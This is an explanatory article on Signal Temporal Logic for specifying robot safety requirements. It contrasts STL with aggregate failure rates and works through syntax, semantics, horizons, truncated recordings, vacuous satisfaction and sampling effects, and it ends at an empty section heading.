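# Signal Temporal Logic for robot safety requirements, compared with aggregate failure rates

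## A robot's run as a signal, and two ways of judging it

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is a formal language for stating what a measured quantity, such as a robot's speed or its distance from the nearest obstacle, must do over time. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004. An engineer writes a requirement as a short formula, for instance that the distance must never drop below half a metre, and a program checks a recording of the robot's movement against it. Most robot tests instead produce a statistic over many trials, such as the share of trials in which the robot finished its task or the number of collisions per kilometre. Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) argue in *ROVER* that such statistics miss the difference between a robot that breaks a safety limit for a moment and recovers, and one that stays beyond the limit, and that STL can express this difference. Whether they are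 right depends a good deal on the statistic and the formula.

### Signals, controllers and runs

A signal is a quantity that has a value at every moment. Bartocci et al. (2018) give the example of an aeroplane in flight, whose position and speed change all the time, as do many quantities inside the engine and wings. A wheeled robot's signals include its speed, heading, turning rate and clearance d(t), the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle at time t.

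The controller is the software that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Roboticists usually call a controller produced by machine learning a policy. Sakano and colleagues trained one for the TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot common in teaching and research. At each step, this policy receives the heading and distance to the goal and 24 laser range readings covering the half-circle in front of the robot. It then picks one of five turning rates, while the forward speed stays constant. The smallest of the 24 readings gives a rough idea of the clearance ahead.

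In their notation the robot moves according to

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t)),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step t (position, heading, speed and so on), $\pi$ is the policy that turns a state into a command, and f stands for the physics that turns a state and a command into the next state. Applying this again and again from a starting state $x_0$ gives a sequence $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T$. One such execution from start to finish, with the signals recorded along the way, is a run. Papers also call it a trace or a rollout. The notation has numbered steps, whereas a physical robot has a clearance between the steps as well, and STL in its original form covers those moments too.

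### Policies that nobody can read

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines a black box as a system whose model is either unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A neural network can therefore be a black box even to the company that owns all its parameters, because nobody can derive from millions or billions of them what the robot will do in a narrow corridor. Engineers can describe a white-box system in equations or in a formal modelling language, and grey-box systems lie between the two. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes the black-box condition in terms of access, with the tester able only to feed in inputs and look at outputs.

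With a white-box model, a tester can sometimes prove that no failure exists, but such proofs have to cover every possible execution, so they tend to fail on large systems. With a black box, the tester can only run the system and observe it. Each successful run adds confidence, but a proof might need infinitely many runs. Corso and colleagues still think black-box testing is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems.

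### A rule for one run, a statistic over many

A tester can check whether a single recorded run obeys a rule. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation, a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. The recording of one flight is enough to tell whether that flight obeyed the rule.

Or she can ask how often things go wrong. For this, Corso and colleagues write $\mathbf{x}$ for the disturbances that the surroundings throw at the system, such as gusts of wind or a pedestrian stepping out, $f(\mathbf{x})$ for the run that results, and $\psi$ for the rule. The failure probability is then

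$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

The bracket is 1 if the run breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all disturbances, weighted by how likely each one is. The simplest way to estimate this number is to run the robot N times, count the runs that break the rule and divide by N. If 3 runs in 1,000 break the rule, the estimate is 0.3%. Testers in this field treat a system as safe when a thorough search finds no failure, or when the estimated probability is below some threshold. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses the same criterion for ships.

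Every failure rate depends on a rule for judging single runs, which is $\psi$ in the formula for the failure probability. The rule can be as crude as "no collision", but it can also be an STL formula. Corso and colleagues present temporal logic as the usual way to define failure before any estimating starts. A tester can therefore use STL and failure rates together, which makes the contrast between them less sharp.

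Researchers who train robot policies mostly judge each run by a simple rule, whether the robot completed its task, and report the percentage of runs that succeeded. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026), which presents a tool that checks simulated robots against STL formulas, points out that this success rate doesn't show by what margin a run succeeded, which safety requirements the robot broke on the way, or whether the success lasted. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) makes a similar criticism and proposes more measures, including path length and smoothness of motion.

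### Two runs that look the same

A wheeled robot that should keep a clearance of at least 0.5 m makes two 60-second runs. In run A, the clearance dips to 0.4 m twelve times, once every five seconds, and each dip lasts a quarter of a second. In run B, the robot comes within 0.4 m of an obstacle once and stays there for three seconds. Here, an excursion is one unbroken stretch of time during which a required condition is false.

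| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Excursions below 0.5 m | 12 | 1 |
| Length of each excursion | 0.25 s | 3 s |
| Total time below 0.5 m | 3 s | 3 s |
| Share of the run below 0.5 m | 5% | 5% |
| Smallest clearance | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| Runs with a violation | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

A tester who knows only the last four rows cannot tell the runs apart. In run A, the robot corrected itself almost immediately each time it got too close, whereas in run B it stayed too close to an obstacle for three seconds, perhaps because the policy did not react or the robot was stuck. This difference matters a lot if the obstacle was a person.

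Some single numbers do distinguish the two runs. The count of excursions does, but it makes run A look twelve times worse. The longest excursion lasts 0.25 s in run A and 3 s in run B, so by that measure run B is worse.

An STL formula can also fail to distinguish the two runs. If it requires a clearance of at least 0.5 m at every moment, both runs violate it. To distinguish them, the formula must allow time for recovery. For example, it could require that whenever the clearance falls below 0.5 m, it returns to at least 0.5 m within two seconds. Run A satisfies this requirement, but run B does not. The example follows a rule that Sakano and colleagues wrote for the TurtleBot3, "Don't Linger Near an Obstacle", which gives the robot 50 time steps to move away once it has come within 0.5 m.

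Run A is not obviously fine either. Its twelve dips at regular intervals suggest that the controller is oscillating, a fault that Sakano and colleagues say tests of single moments overlook. Whoever writes the requirement decides whether to accept run A. A two-second recovery window is one option, and a stricter author could also limit how often the dips may occur.

### The claim, and why a regulator would care

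The sentence under examination comes from the introduction to the ROVER paper: "Unlike aggregate metrics, STL specifications can distinguish brief, recoverable violations from sustained unsafe behavior." Just before it, Sakano and colleagues divide existing methods into two kinds. Some aggregate statistics over many runs, for which they cite Moss and Kochenderfer's work on failure probabilities. Others look at one state at a time, for instance at the distance to an obstacle. In their view, neither kind accounts for requirements that span periods of time or sequences of events.

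The sentence contains two claims, that STL can draw the distinction and that aggregate metrics cannot. Runs A and B already make the first plausible. The second is much stronger, and the introduction offers no argument for it beyond describing existing practice. In the milder wording of the paper's conclusion, the problem is relying solely on aggregate failure rates. Sakano and colleagues also aggregate a good deal themselves, reporting the percentage of runs that satisfy each rule and summary scores over all runs.

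Sakano and colleagues are motivated by certification. They picture an outside regulator who must decide whether a robot is safe enough without access to its policy, and a designer who can access the policy and retrain it. The regulator needs a way to judge the robot from recordings alone, and an STL formula works because checking it requires only the recorded signals. She can also start from a sentence in plain language ("do not linger near an obstacle") and translate it into a formula, though Sakano and colleagues admit that people's translations can be ambiguous.

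A regulator can also help the designer more by reporting which rule a run broke, with the run attached, than by reporting only the percentage of time the robot spent too close. That figure is 5% for both run A and run B, but the repairs would probably differ, with steadier steering for run A and a policy that backs away for run B.

This gives the regulator no assurance about runs she has not seen. Sakano and colleagues say that their method judges the behaviour that occurs in the sampled runs, and that they do not address how to sample so as to catch rare events. For assurance about unseen runs, she still needs an estimate of the probability of failure, which Corso and colleagues consider important for acceptance and certification.

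Mensah and Kress-Gazit provide evidence that the distinction occurs outside invented examples. They tested two learned policies on a simulated robot arm that had to switch on a stove and put a coffee pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50. They then checked the successful runs against a contact force limit of 140 newtons, following a technical specification for robots that work alongside people. The limit was broken in 42 of the OpenVLA-OFT runs and 47 of the π0.5 runs, always while a finger of the gripper was pressing the stove button. Most of these violations were brief rises in force, but others were sustained presses, so they wrote a second requirement that the force must stay below 280 newtons and, whenever it exceeds 140, fall back below 140 within half a second. Only 15 OpenVLA-OFT runs and 12 π0.5 runs failed this requirement, 14 and 9 of them because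 of sustained presses and the rest because of spikes above 280 newtons.

The case partly supports Sakano and colleagues. The success rate did not measure force. But the original limit of 140 newtons was itself an STL requirement, and it treated the two kinds of press alike, just as a crude statistic would. Mensah and Kress-Gazit noticed the difference in the recorded forces and then chose a formula to fit it. And "15 of 49" is again a failure rate, calculated with a better rule. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, similarly combine the two methods, scoring recorded runs against a library of STL rules and reporting the ordinary success rate beside the result. They warn that their thresholds are stand-ins for use in simulation, not certification limits, which a regulator would have to get elsewhere.

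### From programs to signals

STL grew out of work on computer programs. Logicians had been studying "tense logic", with operators for "always" and "at some time", since the 1950s, and Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted one such system to prove programs correct. He concentrated on invariance, meaning that a property holds throughout an execution, and on eventuality, meaning that whenever one situation arises another will follow, as when an operating system eventually grants every request. His framework extended to programs that drive robots, provided that the system evolves in discrete steps. He explicitly left out how long a response takes, though the difference between 10 milliseconds and 10 seconds matters greatly for a robot half a metre from a person. Ron Koymans's metric temporal logic of 1990 attached time intervals to the operators, and in 1991 Rajeev Alur,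 Tomás Feder and Thomas Henzinger followed with a version for dense time, in which there is always a further moment between any two. The basic statements in these logics were still propositions, simply true or false. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, replaced them with conditions on numerical signals, such as d(t) ≥ 0.5. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, use the distance to the nearest obstacle as their example of a quantity for such a condition. Maler and Ničković's later journal version was aimed at simulations of electronic circuits. Its example was a signal whose absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and stay there for at least 300. Sakano and colleagues' rule against sharp turns has the same structure, giving the robot 50 time steps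 to ease its turn and requiring the turn to stay gentle for 5 more.

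## The syntax of Signal Temporal Logic and when a run satisfies a formula

Logicians call a condition such as d(t) ≥ 0.5 a predicate. STL formulas consist of predicates and a handful of operators that join them. Tumova and colleagues give the grammar in a form that suits robots:

$$\varphi ::= \mu(x) \ge 0 \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$$

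The sign ::= means "is any one of the following", and the vertical bars separate the options. So a formula is a predicate, a formula with "not" (¬) in front of it, two formulas joined by "and" (∧), or two formulas joined by "until" ($\mathcal{U}$) with a time window from a to b. Since φ appears on both sides of the definition, any formula can be part of a larger one.

The function μ in the predicate turns the robot's state into one number. For example, the requirement that clearance d be at least 0.5 m becomes d − 0.5 ≥ 0. μ can also combine several signals. A robot that drives at speed v and brakes at 2 m/s² needs v²/4 metres to stop, so d − v²/4 ≥ 0 means that it can still stop before hitting a stationary obstacle. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, allow only comparisons of one variable with a constant, so an engineer using their version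 would first compute the braking margin as a separate signal and then compare it with zero.

### The meaning of each operator

The grammar defines which strings of symbols are formulas. A satisfaction relation gives them meaning. It is written $(x,t) \models \varphi$ and read "run x satisfies φ at time t". When no time is given, a run satisfies a formula if it satisfies it at time 0. The relation has one clause for each option in the grammar.

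$$(x,t) \models \mu(x) \ge 0 \iff \mu(x(t)) \ge 0$$

A predicate holds at time t if the signal values at t meet it. No other moment counts.

$$(x,t) \models \neg\varphi \iff (x,t) \not\models \varphi$$

"Not φ" holds exactly when φ fails.

$$(x,t) \models \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2 \iff (x,t) \models \varphi_1 \text{ and } (x,t) \models \varphi_2$$

"φ₁ and φ₂" holds when both hold at the same t.

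$$(x,t) \models \varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2 \iff \text{for some } t' \text{ with } t+a \le t' \le t+b,\;\; (x,t') \models \varphi_2, \text{ while } (x,r) \models \varphi_1 \text{ whenever } t \le r < t'$$

In words, φ₂ holds at some moment t′ between a and b seconds after t, the moment of evaluation, and φ₁ holds at every moment from t until just before t′. If a is greater than zero, φ₁ must also hold during the first a seconds after t, even though φ₂ holding then does not satisfy the formula.

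The other familiar operators are abbreviations. "φ₁ or φ₂" (∨) stands for ¬(¬φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂), since at least one of two things is true exactly when they are not both false. "φ₁ implies φ₂" (→) stands for ¬φ₁ ∨ φ₂, so an implication also holds whenever φ₁ is false, which causes trouble further on. "Eventually" and "always" come from until:

$$\mathcal{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi \equiv \text{true}\;\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi \qquad\qquad \mathcal{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi \equiv \neg\,\mathcal{F}_{[a,b]}\,\neg\varphi$$

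"Eventually φ", written F, is an until with "true" as its first operand, so it places no condition on the signal before φ holds and requires only that φ hold at some time in the window. "Always φ", written G, means that "not φ" does not hold at any time in the window. Many papers write ◇ for F and □ for G.

### What Maler and Nickovic added

Most of this machinery is older than STL. Linear temporal logic, which descends from Pnueli's work, runs over numbered steps and has an operator X for "at the next step". Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018), in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, show how to write with it that q follows every p after two or three steps:

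$$\mathcal{G}\,\big(p \rightarrow (\mathcal{X}\mathcal{X}q \vee \mathcal{X}\mathcal{X}\mathcal{X}q)\big)$$

Written with the next operator X, the 50-time-step allowance in the rule against lingering near obstacles would take about fifty alternatives, the longest with fifty X's in a row. In dense time X has no meaning, because no moment comes immediately after another. Time windows, which STL took from earlier logics, solve both problems. STL is based most directly on the metric interval temporal logic (MITL) of Alur, Feder and Henzinger, which does not allow windows that consist of a single instant, such as [5, 5].

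Maler and Nickovic based Signal Temporal Logic on a fragment of MITL in which every time window [a, b] has a finite end, a restriction that suits finite recordings. Their numerical predicates map real-valued signals to MITL's propositions in a fixed way. Later definitions, including the one by Tumova and colleagues, allow b to be infinite again.

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a simple, reversible translation from STL to MITL that replaces each predicate with a proposition that is true exactly when the predicate holds. A run satisfies the STL formula if and only if the resulting true-or-false signals satisfy the MITL formula. However, the translation drops the logical relationships between predicates, which a program needs when it searches the formula itself for contradictions.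 For example, "speed above 100" and "speed above 80" become unrelated propositions, although the first implies the second. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore replace overlapping predicates with non-overlapping ones before running such a search.

### Three formulas worked by hand

Take the two 60-second runs from before. In run A, let the clearance drop to 0.4 m from second 4 to second 4.25, again from 9 to 9.25, and so on up to the twelfth dip at second 59. In run B, let the robot stay at 0.4 m from second 20 to second 23. The strictest clearance rule is

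$$\mathcal{G}_{[0,60]}\,(d \ge 0.5).$$

Evaluated at time 0, the formula requires d(t′) ≥ 0.5 at every t′ from 0 to 60. Run A violates this at t′ = 4.1 and run B at t′ = 21, so both runs fail. A single violation is enough, so the other eleven dips in run A and the rest of the three seconds in run B don't change the result.

A formula also has a truth value at every other moment of the run, so evaluating it produces a new true-or-false signal, as Maler and Ničković point out. Outer operators in a formula work on this signal. With a shorter window, $\mathcal{G}_{[0,2]}(d \ge 0.5)$ is false in run B from second 18 to second 23. It is already false at second 18, while the robot is still clear of the obstacle, because the two-second window reaches into the excursion. In run A the same formula is false for 2.25 seconds around each dip, for a total of 27 seconds, compared with 5 seconds in run B.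 Anyone who scored the runs by the share of moments at which this formula is false would rank run A much worse.

A goal with a deadline uses F. If g(t) is the distance to the goal, then

$$\mathcal{F}_{[0,40]}\,(g \le 0.2)$$

holds if the robot comes within 20 cm of the goal at some moment in the first 40 seconds. Arrival at second 37 satisfies it and arrival at second 41 does not, and the verdict alone gives no hint of how close the late robot came. A robot that rolls straight through the goal at second 37 also satisfies it. To require a stay, the engineer puts a G inside the F. The formula $\mathcal{F}_{[0,40]}\,\mathcal{G}_{[0,5]}\,(g \le 0.2)$ holds if a five-second stay at the goal begins at some point in the first 40 seconds. The order matters a great deal. $\mathcal{G}_{[0,40]}\,\mathcal{F}_{[0,5]}\,(g \le 0.2)$ requires that at every moment of the first 40 seconds the robot is at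 the goal now or will be within five seconds. That is a rule for a patrol which keeps coming back. Dokhanchi and colleagues list the two patterns under the names "stabilization" and "oscillation".

Sakano and colleagues name delayed acceleration among the rules they wrote for their robots. One way to write "do not accelerate until the turn has levelled out", with $\dot v$ for the forward acceleration and ω for the turning rate in radians per second, is

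$$(\dot v \le 0)\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,5]}\;(|\omega| \le 0.1).$$

Suppose a robot is in a sharp turn at time 0, comes out of it at second 3 and speeds up at second 3.5. Then t′ = 3 meets both parts of the until clause, and the run passes. If the robot speeds up at second 2 instead, the run fails because no t′ works. Before second 3 the turn is still sharp, and any t′ from second 3 on comes after the forbidden acceleration.

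A robot that never accelerates but is still circling after five seconds also fails, which may surprise the person who wrote the rule. In ordinary English, "do not accelerate until the turn has levelled out" doesn't require the turn to level out, but the until in the grammar requires it to happen within five seconds. Bartocci and colleagues mention that variants of until differ on this point. An engineer who doesn't want the deadline can add the alternative $\vee\;\mathcal{G}_{[0,5]}(\dot v \le 0)$, which lets the circling robot pass.

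As written, the rule covers only a turn that is in progress at time 0. To cover every turn it needs an outer "always":

$$\mathcal{G}_{[0,50]}\,\big(|\omega| > 0.1 \rightarrow (\dot v \le 0)\;\mathcal{U}_{[0,5]}\;(|\omega| \le 0.1)\big)$$

Without the deadline, and apart from the last few seconds, the long formula is equivalent to "at no moment both turn sharply and accelerate", which a tester can check one moment at a time with no temporal logic beyond a single G. The until adds only the requirement that each sharp turn end within five seconds. An until adds more when the present state doesn't show what happened earlier. "Stay out of the kitchen until you have recharged" is such a rule, because a robot in the kitchen looks the same whether or not it visited the charger first. Tumova and colleagues chain two untils to put three events in order. Their formula $(\neg\varphi_3\;\mathcal{U}\;\varphi_2)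 \wedge (\neg\varphi_2\;\mathcal{U}\;\varphi_1)$ forbids the third before the second and the second before the first.

Authors also define until differently at its endpoints. Under the clause above, the robot may start to accelerate at the instant t′ when the turn levels out. Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016), in *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, require φ₁ to hold at t′ as well, so the same robot would break their version of the rule. Maler and Ničković use a "strict" until, which does not require φ₁ to hold at t or t′. Bartocci and colleagues explain that the strict version makes the logic more expressive in dense time, since it can describe events that have no duration, such as the instant at which a switch goes from off to on. A single instant seldom matters for a physical robot, but in a recording with ten samples per second it is one whole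 sample, so two tools can return different verdicts on the same run.

### How much signal a verdict needs

Someone who wants a verdict on a nested formula must know how long to record. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a paper on a software library that checks STL formulas, compute this length from the formula alone. They name it the temporal depth, and other authors call it the horizon:

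$$H(\mu) = 0, \qquad H(\neg\varphi) = H(\varphi), \qquad H(\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2) = \max\{H(\varphi_1), H(\varphi_2)\},$$

$$H(\varphi_1\,\mathcal{U}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2) = b + \max\{H(\varphi_1), H(\varphi_2)\}$$

Evaluating a predicate requires no future signal. "Not" leaves the required duration unchanged, "or" and "and" take the longer of the durations their two parts require, and every temporal operator, including F and G, adds the upper end of its time window. The five-second stay at the goal therefore requires 40 + 5 = 45 seconds. The turning rule with its outer G requires 50 + 5 = 55 seconds, so it can be checked on a 60-second run. Ghosh and colleagues work through $\mathcal{G}_{[0,20]}\mathcal{F}_{[1,6]}\varphi_1 \wedge \mathcal{F}_{[2,25]}\varphi_2$, where the left half requires 20 + 6 = 26 and the right half 25, so the whole formula requires 26.

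Some signals need to cover only part of the time a formula spans. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) computes the required time interval separately for each part of a formula. Checking $\mathcal{G}_{[0,20]}(y > 0 \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[1,6]}(x > 0))$ requires y from 0 to 20 and x from 1 to 26.

The horizon is an upper limit, and many verdicts are certain sooner. Run A breaks the strict clearance rule at second 4, so it fails whatever happens afterwards. Deshmukh and colleagues used this to abort simulations as soon as the verdict was certain. In most of their experiments, on car models and student exercises, this saved 10 to 20 per cent of the simulation time and added less than 1 per cent overhead. A verdict of "satisfied" on a G formula usually takes the full length, because a violation could still occur at the last moment. If the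 window has no end, a finite recording may show that the formula fails but cannot establish that it holds.

### Runs that end too early

A recording can be shorter than a formula's horizon, for example because the robot's battery runs out or the simulator stops when the task is done. Suppose a recording ends at second 30, the clearance has never dropped below 0.5 m, and the robot has not yet reached its goal. The strict clearance rule covers 60 seconds and the goal rule covers 40, so the recording is too short for both.

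When a formula's time window extends past the end of the recording, the usual remedy is to cut the window off there. Bartocci and colleagues describe the result as a strong F ("eventually") and a weak G ("always"). F fails if the event has not happened by the end of the recording, and G holds if nothing has violated it by then. Deshmukh and colleagues compare this with other conventions. Under the weak view, a formula passes if some continuation of the run would satisfy it, and under the strong view, it fails if some continuation would violate it. A checker can also return a third value, "undecided", when both kinds of continuation exist.

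| Convention | Keep 0.5 m clear for 60 s | Reach the goal within 40 s |
|---|---|---|
| Windows cut off at the end | satisfied | violated |
| Weak view | satisfied | satisfied |
| Strong view | violated | violated |
| Three values | undecided | undecided |

All four rows concern the same 30 seconds of robot behaviour, so the percentage of satisfied runs depends on the convention if some recordings are short. Under the first two rows, a policy whose runs tend to end early gets credit for seconds in which nobody observed it.

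Cut-off windows cause the worst errors in nested formulas. For example, $\mathcal{F}_{[0,40]}\,\mathcal{G}_{[1,5]}\,(g \le 0.2)$ is meant to require that the robot is at the goal from one to five seconds after some moment. In the run that stops at second 30, the inner window evaluated at second 30 covers seconds 31 to 35, which were not recorded. A G over an empty window holds because no moment in it violates the condition. The inner formula is therefore true at second 30, so the run satisfies the whole formula wherever the robot is. With $\mathcal{G}_{[0,5]}$ inside, the result is less absurd but still wrong, because being at the goal in the last recorded instant is enough.

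Test software often ends runs too early to check a formula in full. Mensah and Kress-Gazit's sample evaluation loop, for example, exits as soon as the simulator reports the task as done, which is sensible for measuring success but leaves no way to check whether the success lasts. A tester can either keep the robot running for at least the horizon of the longest formula or shorten the outer window so that the horizon fits the recording, as the turning rule does with its 50-second window in a 60-second run. Runs that are still too short should be counted separately from passes and failures.

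### Rules that a run never puts to the test

An implication holds whenever its condition is false, so the rule "if the robot comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle, it must move away within two seconds" holds in every run through an empty hall. This is called vacuous satisfaction. According to *Bounded Loops*, a 2026 paper on control software for AI agents, Beer and colleagues described the problem in 2001 for model checkers (programs that search all behaviours of a design's model), and commercial model checkers now test for it routinely. Dokhanchi and colleagues give the standard example, "whenever a request arrives, an acknowledgement must eventually follow". If a modelling error prevents any request from arriving, the design passes and the error stays hidden.

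How serious this problem is depends on what the tester wants to know. A robot that never comes near an obstacle has behaved well, and "satisfied" is the correct verdict, but the run provides no evidence about what the policy does when the robot gets too close. Suppose that in 90 of 100 runs the robot never comes within 0.5 m of anything, and that in four of the other ten it fails to move away in time. The satisfaction rate is 96 per cent over all runs and 60 per cent over the ten that tested the rule. Both rates are correct, but a regulator who sees only the first will probably overestimate how well the robot recovers.

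One extra check per run detects vacuous satisfaction. If the run satisfies $\mathcal{G}\,\neg(d < 0.5)$, the condition never arose and the implication held vacuously. Dokhanchi and colleagues generalise this check to recorded runs and real-time formulas, and report the runs that satisfy a requirement only vacuously. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' library, the engineer instead marks each signal as an input from the surroundings or an output of the system. In their example, whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units. In one run the request never reaches 3, so the formula holds, and an ordinary score shows a margin of 1, which looks like a normal pass. With the inputs held fixed, the score is infinite because no change to the grant signal could violate the formula, so the engineer knows that the run did not test the requirement.

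A formula can also be so badly written that every possible run satisfies it. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people with a working knowledge of temporal logic to formalise requirements written in English. One of these required a vehicle's speed v to exceed 100 at some moment within the first 30 seconds and then to remain that high for another 20. A participant with a background in formal logic answered

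$$\mathcal{F}_{[0,30]}\,\big(v > 100 \rightarrow \mathcal{G}_{[0,20]}\,(v > 100)\big).$$

If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment, which satisfies the F. If the speed stays above 100 for all 30 seconds, the G is true at time 0, which also satisfies the F. Every run therefore satisfies the formula, even one where the car stays parked. The mistake is using an implication inside an F, where the engineer nearly always wants "and". An implication belongs inside a G, where the condition has to trigger something each time it arises. Dokhanchi and colleagues built a tool that catches this kind of error before anyone runs a test. It looks for formulas that are always true or never true, redundant parts, and parts that don't affect the verdict.

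### Formulas that look backwards

Everything so far evaluates a formula at time t by looking at what comes after t. That suits a tester with a finished recording. Software that watches a robot during operation has no access to the future, and for this purpose STL has mirror images of its operators. The basic one is "since" ($\mathcal{S}$):

$$(x,t) \models \varphi_1\,\mathcal{S}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2 \iff \text{for some } t' \text{ with } t-b \le t' \le t-a,\;\; (x,t') \models \varphi_2, \text{ while } (x,r) \models \varphi_1 \text{ whenever } t' < r \le t$$

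At some moment between a and b seconds ago, φ₂ held, and φ₁ has held ever since. Two abbreviations follow in the same way as F and G. "Once" ($\mathcal{O}_{[a,b]}\varphi \equiv \text{true}\;\mathcal{S}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$) means that φ held at some moment in the past window, and "historically" ($\mathcal{H}_{[a,b]}\varphi \equiv \neg\mathcal{O}_{[a,b]}\neg\varphi$) that it held throughout. A rule for a warehouse robot could be that it may drive faster than 0.3 m/s only if somebody has pressed "start" and nobody has pressed "stop" since:

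$$v > 0.3 \rightarrow (\neg\text{stop})\;\mathcal{S}\;\text{start}$$

The rule about turning and accelerating can also be written to look back in time. The formula $\dot v > 0 \rightarrow \mathcal{H}_{[0,1]}(|\omega| \le 0.1)$ allows acceleration only after one full second of nearly straight driving. It isn't equivalent to the until formula, but a monitor can evaluate it as soon as the robot starts to accelerate, using readings it already has.

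Yamaguchi and colleagues consider past operators more suitable for monitoring for exactly this reason. They describe systems in which a monitor triggers a safe fallback, such as stopping, when an untrusted component misbehaves, and a verdict that depends on future readings is of little use there. Where the requirement does look ahead, they convert it. Take "when the emergency stop is pressed, the speed must fall to 0.01 m/s or less within one second", or $\text{pressed} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}_{[0,1]}(v \le 0.01)$. Their procedure moves the evaluation to the end of the horizon, one second later, and turns the window around:

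$$\mathcal{O}_{[1,1]}(\text{pressed}) \rightarrow \mathcal{O}_{[0,1]}(v \le 0.01)$$

If someone was pressing the button exactly one second ago, the speed must have been low enough at some point since. The monitor checks this at every moment, which replaces an outer G. The conversion works only for bounded windows, and it delays the result by the length of the horizon. No rewriting can avoid this delay, because until the second is over, the robot might still stop in time.

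Mensah and Kress-Gazit restrict SPECOLA to past-time formulas so that the tool can update every verdict at each step of the simulation. Their notation can be confusing because they use the letters G and F for "historically" and "once". In SPECOLA, G[0,1s] refers to the last second, but in a formula by Tumova and colleagues it refers to the next one. One SPECOLA example requires the torque commands sent to a robot arm's two wrist joints to stay within 12 newton metres over G[0,1s]. Read as a future-time formula, it would limit torque commands that the controller has not yet sent.

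Backward windows can also extend beyond the recorded signal, at the start of the run instead of the end. If the checker cuts them off at time 0, "historically, for the last second" covers only the first tenth of a second when the robot has been running for that long. A robot that switches on mid-turn, levels out and immediately accelerates would then pass the backward acceleration rule if its first reading was recorded after the turn.

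## Dense time and what happens between sensor samples

STL's satisfaction relation depends on the clearance at every moment in a time window. A robot's log holds perhaps ten clearance readings per second, with no measurements between them, so whoever builds a checker has to decide which moments to evaluate.

Under the dense-time semantics, the time variables t, t′ and r range over the real numbers, so a G formula covers every moment in its window, whether or not a sensor took a reading then. Under the sampled semantics, which many papers call discrete-time, the variables range only over the sample numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that one set of definitions serves for both. In their sampled version, readings arrive at a fixed period Δ, so sample i is the reading at time iΔ. In their dense version, a signal may change at any moment and any number of times per second,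 as long as it changes only finitely often in any finite interval. Maler and Nickovic require this condition, called finite variability, of the signals their monitors check, and real robots easily meet it.

### Passing at every sample and failing in between

Suppose a logger records run A, with its twelve quarter-second dips to 0.4 m, once per second. If the readings fall on whole seconds, twelve of the sixty fall within a dip and the run fails the strict clearance rule. If the logger starts half a second later, every reading misses the dips and the run passes. In dense time the run fails either way. The logger's start time also changes the statistics. The share of readings below 0.5 m is 20% in the first log and 0% in the second, while the true share of time is 5%.

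Ten readings per second would catch all twelve dips but can still miss shorter ones. Take a robot that drives past a table leg at 2 m/s, on a straight line that comes within 0.49 m of the leg. Its readings happen to fall 0.05 seconds before and 0.05 seconds after the closest point, when it is 0.1 m away from that point along its path. Both readings are

$$\sqrt{0.49^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.5001 \text{ m},$$

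and all the others are larger. The strict rule holds at every sample, yet for almost the whole tenth of a second between those two readings the robot was closer than 0.5 m.

With F, sampling can instead make a satisfied requirement look violated. A robot that rolls through its goal between two readings satisfies "eventually at the goal" in dense time but fails it at the samples. A recovery rule contains both a G and an F, so sampling can cause either error. The samples can miss an excursion altogether, or they can miss a short recovery between two readings, which makes two brief excursions look like one long one.

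Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, mix the two semantics. Their method lets a designer and a testing company jointly compute how well a run satisfies a formula, without the company seeing the recording or the designer seeing the formula. They call their setting dense-time because readings carry real-valued timestamps and may come at irregular intervals, but they evaluate formulas only at the readings, so a window can contain none. Their example signal has the values 3, 11, −2 and −3 at times 0, 5, 7 and 10. Under their definitions, $\mathcal{F}_{[1,4]}(x \ge 0)$ fails at time 0 with a score of minus infinity, although the readings on either side of the window are both positive. $\mathcal{G}_{[1,4]}(x \ge 100)$ holds at time 0, because no reading contradicts it. If a robot's lidar dropped out for three seconds, a window inside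 the gap would count as safe driving under a G and as a failure to recover under an F.

### Seconds, steps and sensors with different rates

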